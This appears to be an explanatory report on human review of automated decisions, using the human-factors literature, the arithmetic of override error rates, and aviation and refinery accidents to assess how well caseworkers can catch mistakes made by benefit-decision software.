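Competing work does not always make people rely more on the machine, however. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 study in which operators let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light, but "much more often stepped in" and overrode it when loads were heavy. They may have trusted it less with difficult work, or wanted more control when more was at stake. An agency therefore can't be sure whether a heavier caseload will make its reviewers override the system more or less often.

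### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-point scale for the later stages. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Baum and Laux's gate corresponds to level 5 or below, and their switch to level 6 or above.

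A caseworker who enters at the third stage receives the product of the first two. If a register supplied an outdated address or attached another person's income to the file, the recommendation may follow logically from the wrong facts, and the caseworker can examine the reasoning, if the agency shows it, and find nothing wrong. Automation can therefore be nominally low at the point of decision but high in the earlier stages, where the reviewer can't see it.

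Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level of automation mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. This assumes that the effect on people is predictable, which Jamieson and Skraaning doubt. In a reply to Kaber, another researcher, they wrote that human factors models had "shown little utility in predicting performance outcomes" over twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control. They cited their own paper, which was still in preparation, but the objection seems important because those simulators are closer to real work than most laboratory tasks. The levels are useful for describing how an agency has divided a decision between staff and software, but they are a weak basis for promising that review will work at level 5 and fail at level 6.

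### From the control room to the office

How far the theory applies to offices depends partly on feedback. Bainbridge noted that people who control a process by hand often see the results within seconds and correct their own mistakes. A caseworker may never learn the outcome, and so can't correct a bad override or learn from it. To keep skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An employment office could likewise let staff decide some cases without the tool, which would maintain their interviewing skills and knowledge of the rules. But they would not get better at predicting who will find work unless someone told them who did. Caseworkers may never have had that skill for automation to erode.

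The half-hour limit on attention was found in people watching displays where almost nothing happened, whereas a caseworker opens a new file every few minutes and has to act on it. Few benefit decisions have to be made in seconds, which helps because, as Bainbridge observed, people can be "impressive problem solvers" without time pressure but are less effective under it. An agency can reintroduce that pressure by setting a high caseload.

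Extra time helps most when the reviewer can work out the right answer. Suppose software calculates a family's entitlement from published rules. A caseworker with the rules, the file and half an hour can redo the calculation, so the task Bainbridge called impossible can be done, though slowly. The Swedish tool makes a prediction, so a caseworker can't look up the right answer, even with more time. The caseworker can check the facts the tool used, but then has to weigh their own prediction against the tool's.

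Caseworkers can also get information the software lacks by asking the jobseeker, while an operator and a control computer largely depend on the same instruments. This is probably the best reason to expect office reviewers to improve on software, even when the software predicts better than they do from the facts in the file.

Agencies often hope to use that advantage by giving routine cases to the machine and unusual ones to people. The EDPS warns that systems often fail to detect when they have reached their limits, and that a system that does detect high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case over. Its example is a welfare system that should alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. If the system does this reliably, the caseworker gets mostly hard cases, with few easy ones for comparison. Otherwise the caseworker has to find the hard cases among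 hundreds of ordinary ones, which brings back the problem of attention. Combining people and machines can also produce what the EDPS, quoting Crootof and colleagues, calls "the worst of both worlds", where people make the software slower and less consistent while its speed and rigidity make their judgement worse.

### When overrides reduce errors

If 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong ones corrects 20 and leaves 30. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 10% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 95 errors. The agency then has 125 errors instead of the 50 it would have had without the reviewer.

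The rates in this example are invented, but researchers have measured real ones in simulators and with reviewers. The reviewer here changed 115 outputs (11.5%), and only 20 of those changes were right.

The general condition follows from the same steps. Let *p* be the system's error rate, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the false-override rate, meaning the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Without review, the share of wrong decisions is *p*. With review, it is the errors missed plus the errors added:

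p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Review reduces errors if this is smaller than *p*. Subtracting p(1 − d) from both sides leaves (1 − p)f < dp, and dividing by (1 − p) gives the break-even condition:

f < d · p / (1 − p)

Put simply, a reviewer has to make more right overrides than wrong ones. In the example, that means fewer than 20 false overrides among 950 correct outputs, or a rate below 2.1%. The limit tightens quickly as the system improves:

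| System's error rate (p) | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Caught when d = 0.4 | Break-even false-override rate (f) | Required ratio of d to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% | 9 to 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% | 19 to 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% | 99 to 1 |

The last column shows how well a reviewer must tell wrong outputs from right ones for overrides to reduce errors. If a system errs 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only four times as likely, but that would be enough for a system with a higher error rate. The Swedish tool was wrong 32% of the time by the agency's figures, and at that rate the same reviewer would cut the errors in 1,000 cases from 320 to 260.

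This is a numerical version of Bainbridge's irony, since a better system needs a more discriminating reviewer. The limit on false overrides may be stricter than the table suggests, because the table holds detection at 40% throughout, and detection will fall if reviewers pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. At an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 20%, the limit is 0.2%, or about two false overrides in 1,000 cases.

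Urging reviewers to be more sceptical can backfire for a related reason. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation *misuse*, and neglecting automation that would have helped is usually called *disuse*. Reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct outputs, so the total falls from 50 errors to 49. After a training course about automation bias, the reviewer catches 60% of errors but wrongly reverses 5% of correct outputs. The total rises to about 68, even though the course made the reviewer more sceptical, as intended.

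A cautious reviewer can do better than the more active reviewers in these examples. A caseworker who overrides only on learning a decisive fact that the system did not have might catch just 10% of errors, but wrongly reverse only one correct output in 1,000. The 50 errors would then fall to about 46, which is a small gain. Opacity can make this rule hard to follow, because the caseworker needs to know which facts the system used, though not necessarily how it combined them.

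The formula assumes a yes-or-no output, where reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one. If there are three or more possible answers, or the output is an amount of money, a reviewer can correctly reject an output and replace it with another mistake. The detection rate should then count only the errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. Averages can also mislead, because individuals differ widely in how they use automation, as Parasuraman and Riley found. One reviewer may improve decisions while another makes them worse, so an agency would ideally know both rates for each reviewer.

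### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors treats a family wrongly left without money and a family wrongly paid as equally bad. Few people would agree. Let *k* be the number of times worse it is to leave a wrong output standing than to make a false override. The condition becomes:

f < k · d · p / (1 − p)

Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs is a recommendation to suspend a family's benefit, and 50 of the families are entitled to it. If a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, *k* is 10 and the limit rises from 2.1% to 21%. The reviewer from the first example, who added so many errors, now reduces the harm from 500 units (50 × 10) to 395. The remaining 30 wrongful suspensions account for 300 of those units (30 × 10), and the 95 new wrongful payments account for the rest. This reviewer breaks even when *k* is 4.75.

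If each output instead tells the agency to keep paying, the harms of the two kinds of error are swapped. A false override now takes money from a family entitled to it, so *k* is one tenth and the limit falls to about 0.2%. The same values therefore support giving staff wide freedom to reverse suspensions but very little to reverse approvals. A single rule for all overrides, such as a cap on the override rate, would be wrong for at least one of these two kinds of decision.

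The Swedish agency makes it easier to refuse a place against the tool's advice than to grant one. That could be right if giving a place to the wrong person causes a much larger loss than wrongly refusing one, or if caseworkers make more mistakes when they overrule a "no". The agency's volume goals suggest that the cost of places matters a good deal. But the agency pays for a misallocated place, while the jobseeker loses out from a wrongful refusal, so *k* depends on whose losses count, which software engineers can't settle by testing the tool.

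Reviewing also takes time. With an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 40%, a reviewer catches one error in every 250 files. An agency might accept that if the error would have made someone lose their home, but prefer to use the staff elsewhere if it would only have delayed a form.

At the other extreme, almost any reviewer improves on a system that is usually wrong. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 59% of the families in its travel-data check were eligible. If we treat each suspension as a yes-or-no output, the error rate *p* is at least 0.59, and a reviewer who caught 40% of the errors could have wrongly reversed up to 58% of the justified suspensions and still reduced the total number of errors. Deciding which suspensions to reverse by coin toss would also have reduced it. Stopping such a system makes more sense than reversing its outputs one at a time.

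### Deciding when to pause

Someone first has to notice that the system has become so unreliable. Suppose each reviewer checks 40 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about eleven minutes per case, and catches 40% of the errors. If the software normally gets 2% of cases wrong, a reviewer sees an average of 0.8 wrong outputs a day and catches 0.32, or roughly one every three days. If a fault raises the error rate to 10%, the reviewer sees four wrong outputs a day and catches 1.6.

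That is a fivefold rise, but one person could easily miss it. If the errors occur independently, a reviewer will catch none on about one in five days with the fault. A reviewer who raises the alarm after catching two or more errors in a day would do so on about half of the days with the fault and roughly one in 24 days without it. In an office of 25 reviewers, this rule would produce about one false alarm a day when there is no fault. If each reviewer had stop-the-line authority and followed this rule, the system would hardly ever run.

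The same 25 reviewers can do far better if they pool their reports. Together they check 1,000 cases a day and catch eight errors on a normal day and 40 on a day with the fault. The normal count commonly varies by about three by chance. An office that paused the system after 20 catches in a day would almost certainly stop it on the first day of the fault, and would stop it by mistake about once in 4,000 working days. Frontline staff can still hold the power to pause, but they need a shared count to use it well.

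Real reports would be messier, because reviewers don't know which of their overrides are right. If they also reverse 10% of correct outputs, the office logs about 106 overrides on a normal day and 130 during the fault. The daily count varies by about ten by chance, so the fault might take several days to become clear. Checking which overrides were correct, or counting only those where the reviewer found a definite mistake, could reveal it sooner.

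Pooling fails altogether when the errors look plausible to everyone. It averages out luck, such as which reviewer got a bad file or was tired that afternoon, but it can't supply evidence that no reviewer has. Suppose the fault attaches outdated income records to claims, and every reviewer sees those same records. The software now makes 80 more errors a day, but each looks like a sound decision. If reviewers catch 2% of these instead of 40%, the daily total rises from eight to 9.6, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary day. Hiring another 25 reviewers wouldn't help, because they would see the same outdated records.

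Bainbridge described a similar danger in industrial plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault and so "camouflage" it until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore thought automatic systems should fail obviously. An office system can hide a fault in much the same way when it fills a gap in someone's record with a typical value, because the reviewer sees a believable number instead of an error message. To find such faults, an agency needs evidence from outside the file, which it can get by, for example, picking cases at random and asking the claimants or their employers for the facts.

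How much evidence an agency should require before pausing a system depends on what the pause does. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying while the crew deals with the problem. Benefit systems include both kinds of process. An agency can stop issuing new suspensions with little immediate harm to claimants, although some wrongful payments will continue. If it halts the software that pays the benefits, every family loses money, including those whose payments were correct.

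## Simulator experiments in aviation and process control

For decades, researchers have measured how often people catch planted errors in simulated cockpits, air traffic control rooms and industrial plants, often by comparing participants who use automation with others who work by hand. Most of the participants are students, though, and researchers disagree about whether the results hold for professionals.

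### Noticing a failure and taking over

Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran an early test of out-of-the-loop performance decline. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and had to continue without it when it failed. They took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the delay was associated with low *situation awareness*, knowledge of what is happening in the task and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively taking in the program's answers.

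The loss also depended on how much control participants kept. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that it was greatest in a group with a "consensual" system, which they compare to an aid that proposes a plan and carries it out once the person agrees. Caseworkers who confirm recommendations do much the same, but their software seldom stops and leaves them to finish the job alone. More often it keeps running and gives a wrong answer, which they have to notice themselves.

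Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked participants in a simulated flight to catch the failures of an automated monitoring system while doing other tasks. Participants missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures efficiently however reliable the automation was. This gives some support to the EDPS's advice that operators should have no other tasks while they review. But following that advice may not be enough, because Endsley and Kiris's participants had only one task and still lost track of it.

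### Errors of omission and commission

People who rely on automation can miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an *omission error*) or follow a wrong recommendation (a *commission error*). In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only the flight instruments did better.

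An omission error in a benefits office may leave nothing to override, because no reviewer receives a claim that the fraud filter fails to flag. Commission errors are closer to what reviewers are there to prevent, and professionals make them too.

In a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues summarise, pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid told them which kind of icing they had, while another also recommended a response. Both aids increased correct decisions when they were right and reduced them when they were wrong, even though the pilots could feel the aircraft moving in ways that contradicted the wrong advice. The reduction was greater with the aid that also recommended a response.

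Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The controllers did better with the aid when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, similarly found that people made more accurate decisions with an aid than without one when the aid was right, and more errors when it was wrong.

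Adding a second person may not prevent automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that the bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Separate verification by two people, which the AI Act requires for some biometric matches, should help if neither person knows what the other decided.

### Checking everything and still getting it wrong

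Manzey and colleagues' experiments come closer to a reviewer's job, because participants had to accept or reject a specific diagnosis they could check. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking or stuck-open valve. The student then had to identify it and order the right repair.

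After a training session, one group of 14 students worked by hand throughout, while three other groups of 14 had an aid for most of the experiment. The simplest aid only named the fault. The second also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis.

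The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially difficult to diagnose. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the wrong advice very likely caused the extra errors.

Only seven of those 18 students had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid and ordered the wrong repair anyway. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. If caseworkers behave similarly, a log showing that someone opened every document in a file is weak evidence of a real review.

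Even so, the aid made the students more accurate overall. They identified about 100% of faults correctly when the aid was right, while the group working by hand averaged 91% over the same period. With the planted error included, the aid was wrong about one fault in 19, or 5.3%. The students cut this error rate to about 2.3%, because 24 of the 42 rejected the wrong diagnosis and they almost never rejected a correct one. Their overrides easily met the break-even condition. In Skitka and colleagues' flight task, by contrast, students did better without an aid.

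Similar numbers of students followed the wrong diagnosis with each aid: six with the simplest, seven with the one that listed actions, and five with the most automated. But confirming the most complex faults took more effort, because students had to adjust the system and watch what happened, and those with the most automated aid skipped this step more often. A comparable check in an office might be phoning an employer instead of just reading the file.

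Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with nearly the same task (Lorenz and others, 2002). One of its aids acted automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within a fixed time. Participants with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than those who had to carry out the actions themselves, and coped better when it later failed completely. A compulsory wait may therefore encourage more checking than a "confirm" button that a hurried person can press immediately. However, the groups worked under different time pressure and improved a lot with practice, so the result is hard to interpret.

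### What experience of a failure changes

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated aid. They varied how many correct diagnoses it gave before the final wrong one, and whether students had seen it fail at the start of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Whether the aid had just been right five or 20 times made no significant difference.

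Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking carefully. Over the long sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. Seeing a failure seems to have influenced students' checking more than the warning that both groups received.

Right after the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not made all the necessary checks. Four had made them but couldn't correctly recall the results, and three of these reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason.

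Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions after a simulated flight were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but which were not there. A caseworker's written reasons for accepting an output could therefore be sincere but wrong, which limits what an agency can learn from them.

The rates vary widely. In two earlier experiments by Manzey's group, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from this kind of aid. An agency would be unwise to use any of these figures to estimate its own reviewers' detection rate.

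### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many designers assume that a more automated system works better in routine use but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this view, which they had tested in a 2014 meta-analysis. They call the trade-off the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, a single ranking that combines the stages and levels of automation.

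The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Because few experiments reported the size of their effects, the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The resulting correlations run from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
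|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistently the results pointed in one direction, but not how large the losses were. "Breakdown" here means only that the automation stopped and people had to do the whole task by hand. The situation awareness row is more relevant to reviewers because it includes errors such as following wrong advice. More automation went with lower awareness in five experiments and higher awareness in two, and made no difference in four.

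The researchers concluded that the harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If the boundary is real, an agency might do better to show caseworkers an analysis of the case without a recommendation.

But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey's group, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. In the 2012 capsule experiment, the loss also appeared at a later stage of automation. Students whose aid only named the fault or also recommended actions improved at controlling the capsule by hand. Only students whose aid also carried out the actions got slightly worse, and no group got worse at diagnosing faults.

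Studies of wrong advice provide better support for the boundary. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots lost more accuracy with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found the largest losses in simulated military decisions when an aid recommended a specific best option. But the capsule students followed wrong advice about equally often with all three aids, so removing the recommendation may help in some tasks and not in others.

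### The dispute over professional operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The experiment compared carrying out procedures manually with using software at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

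Jamieson and Skraaning had begun to doubt the theory when they reanalysed older simulator studies, as they explain in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases, but they did not find the expected loss of performance.

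In another reanalysis, they tried to classify six realistic scenarios by degree of automation. Almost any classification was possible, depending on whether they counted, for example, how often the automation acted or for how long. Agencies would probably have the same difficulty. It is hard to say, for instance, whether the Swedish tool, which formally only advises, is more or less automated than the Polish one.

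A third study, from 2002, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but found no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning noted that the participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, and worked alone instead of in crews. But their summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, so the study is weaker evidence about professionals than the table suggests.

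Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed crews was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that the automation never failed. The software supported crews as they tested the plant's pressure relief system, and the planted fault was a valve that did not close. Software that still works should help people deal with a broken valve, so the results can't show what happens when the software itself is wrong. An office study would make the same mistake if it tested whether caseworkers catch wrong recommendations by giving them difficult claims with correct recommendations.

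Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty under more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect, and they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

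Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this criticism in 2018. They pointed out that their awareness measure had detected differences between scenarios, and that experiments with similar methods in the same laboratory had detected the effects they were designed to find. This partly answers the objections about measurement and sample size, but does not address the objection that the software never failed. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they responded to each of the five points and kept their sceptical conclusion.

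Other studies of complex work disagree on whether more automation reduces awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning list three earlier studies, with military personnel or air traffic controllers, in which it did not. In one of these, by Metzger and Parasuraman, a faulty aid still did harm, so finding no effect from the *degree* of automation does not rule out such harm. By contrast, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness.

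The disagreement is partly about whether findings from simple tasks can ever predict performance in complex ones. Jamieson and Skraaning hold that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that complex ones are essentially unpredictable. This is a serious objection to designing a control room based on the capsule experiments. It seems less serious for a caseworker who reviews one file at a time, since that job may be more like checking a diagnosis than running a reactor.

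More recently, researchers have debated what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents to show how intricate such failures are, and later answered a series of commentaries. The definition also matters in offices, where a programmer might say that software worked if it correctly applied its rules to outdated facts, but a family that lost its benefit as a result would say it failed. An experiment that plants only obvious malfunctions would miss this kind of error.

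Studies also disagree about whether partly automated driving changes drivers' mental workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine these studies in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

The nuclear experiments are good reason to doubt that adding automation always makes people worse at handling failures. They are much weaker evidence that professionals will catch wrong advice, and the studies of pilots and controllers suggest that professionals often miss it. An agency that relies on reviewers mainly needs to know whether they will notice a bad output, which is a different question from whether to automate a little more or less.

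### From the simulator to the office

Manzey and colleagues point out that over-reliance normally develops over months and years. Their participants had only hours, so the researchers suspect their experiments underestimate how much people lose the ability to work by hand. The finding that 20 correct diagnoses had no more effect than five is weak evidence of how a caseworker would behave after seeing 5,000.

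The capsule students also learned about their mistakes almost at once. After a wrong repair order, the warning light stayed red and they had to keep controlling the system by hand. This feedback is probably part of why one early failure made them so much more careful. Swedish caseworkers rarely get such feedback and may have experienced hundreds of failures without noticing any of them.

A simulator is a better test of whether people notice an error than of whether they dare to act on it. The students risked nothing by rejecting a diagnosis, and no manager had told them to follow the aid in most cases. Mosier and colleagues tried to add pressure by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this finding came only from a later analysis, and conscientious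 pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way. These experiments don't recreate the position of a caseworker who needs a colleague's approval to override and may later have to defend the decision.

Finally, the experimenters had to choose errors that participants could detect. Each capsule fault had its own pattern of symptoms, and the students could open the readings that showed when a diagnosis was wrong. A caseworker can check a benefit calculation similarly, but has no equivalent readings for checking a prediction about a jobseeker. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well people review such predictions.

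## Accident investigations and pilots' reports

Simulators can't reproduce years of trust in a machine, or the fear of dying if it fails. Accident investigators can use flight recorders and control-room logs to reconstruct, often to the second, how people behaved with that trust and fear. But they study disasters, so they miss the ordinary days when automation goes wrong and people cope.

### Air France 447

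On 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris carrying 228 people. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its final report in July 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic. Shortly after two in the morning, the captain was resting and two co-pilots were flying the plane on autopilot at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected.

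The pilot flying took over, moved the stick sharply from side to side and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other pilot said "we've lost the speeds". Neither pilot called for the procedure for this failure, which gave fixed settings for pitch and engine power. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the disconnection, a continuous stall warning began. It meant that the wings were about to stop holding the aircraft up and the crew had to lower the nose. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

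The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one wrong for at most 61. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had a "simple" loss of airspeed data and never realised that they were stalling.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the pilots saw only a rapid series of messages about functions they had lost, none of which gave the disagreement as the cause. The stall warning was also confusing because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, when the computers rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice the pilot reacted by pulling up, which silenced it.

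Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised the procedure in a simulator, but without the many messages they faced that night. The BEA also pointed out that trainees know roughly which failure is coming, so they don't learn how it feels to be startled. *The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* (2017) supports this, since 20 airline pilots had more difficulty following the stall recovery steps when the stall surprised them.

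According to the BEA, the designers assumed in their safety model that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The pilots' first reactions unsettled the aircraft, which made the fault harder to diagnose, and no other safeguard remained.

### The 737 MAX and its cut-out switches

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were in a position closer to a reviewer's. The automation was still working but acting on false data, and they had switches that could stop it.

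The software, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), made the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose pointed too high, as AirlineRatings explains. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle tips the nose up or down. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser with thumb switches that drive an electric motor. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS used the same motor to push the nose down for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the thumb switches, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go.

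Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times. The captain countered it with the thumb switches, then handed control to the first officer, who used them less. *Lion Air Flight 610*, an online summary of the Indonesian investigation, reports that the first officer pulled on the control column with 103 pounds of force near the end. Neither pilot used the two cut-out switches between the seats, which would have disconnected the motor.

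Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to the same summary, the company assumed pilots would recognise the problem immediately and override the system by hand. Pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, which ended with using the cut-out switches. But a pilot would expect a runaway stabiliser to keep moving, whereas MCAS stopped and started. The faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Pulling back on the column, the natural reaction, had stopped automatic nose-down movement on earlier 737s but did not stop MCAS. Indonesian investigators concluded that the aircraft crashed because nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

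After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines what a faulty sensor could do and reminded pilots of the cut-out switches. The FAA still considered the aircraft airworthy, and it responded to a systematic fault by relying on pilots' overrides instead of pausing flights.

The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had more information when the same thing happened to them in March 2019. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), the first officer called for the cut-out switches about 35 seconds after the first automatic nose-down movement, and the captain agreed. They used the override, but the aircraft still crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

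The cut-out switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but left it where MCAS had put it, with the nose still tending down. They also disconnected the pilots' own thumb switches, whereas on the previous 737 model one of the two cut-out switches had cut off only the automatic commands. The pilots could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes very stiff at high speed. The first officer tried it and said that it was not working. About half a minute before the recording ended, the crew used the electric motor again, which they could do only by switching the cut-out switches back. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

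In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the Lion Air pilots had little epistemic access because they did not know the software existed. The Ethiopian pilots knew which switch to use, but it gave them too little causal power to repair the damage. Similarly, HMRC's pause did not restore suspended payments.

Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The final report from Ethiopia's investigators names MCAS activation as the only probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2023), objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* recounts that the NTSB disputed that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable, and pointed to the crew's response, their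 management of engine thrust and the airline's training. Lower thrust would have kept the speed down and made the wheel easier to turn. Each side had an interest in the answer, because the airline was Ethiopian and the manufacturer and its regulator were American. Still, the NTSB's points seem compatible with the Ethiopian finding. A better response might have saved the aircraft, but an override is a weak safeguard if it works only when pilots also manage their speed well during several simultaneous warnings.

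Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months after the second crash. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS acts only if two sensors agree, activates only once per false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots can now overpower MCAS without first identifying the fault. Boeing also updated the manuals and training.

### Alarm floods at Milford Haven

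Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had about five hours to think before an explosion on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm that morning disturbed several of the refinery's processing units. Staff shut most of them down but kept trying to run one. At 1.23 pm, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from that unit and exploded, injuring 26 people.

An *alarm flood* occurs when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. A common industry threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In the 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, and could do little more than silence them.

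*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists what else went wrong. A control valve was shut but the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel that the operators thought was draining. An overview of the process might have shown that more was flowing in than out, but the screens didn't provide one. The operators also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Formal authority to stop work would have helped only if someone had realised it was time to use it.

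A case-management system can cause a slower version of the same problem. Suppose the software attaches a warning to three out of four files, mostly about missing postcodes or old phone numbers. A warning that someone else's income appears in the file will look much like the rest. Even a reviewer with plenty of time may learn to click past the warnings because they rarely matter. Adding a warning about automation errors would probably make this worse.

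### How often automation surprises pilots

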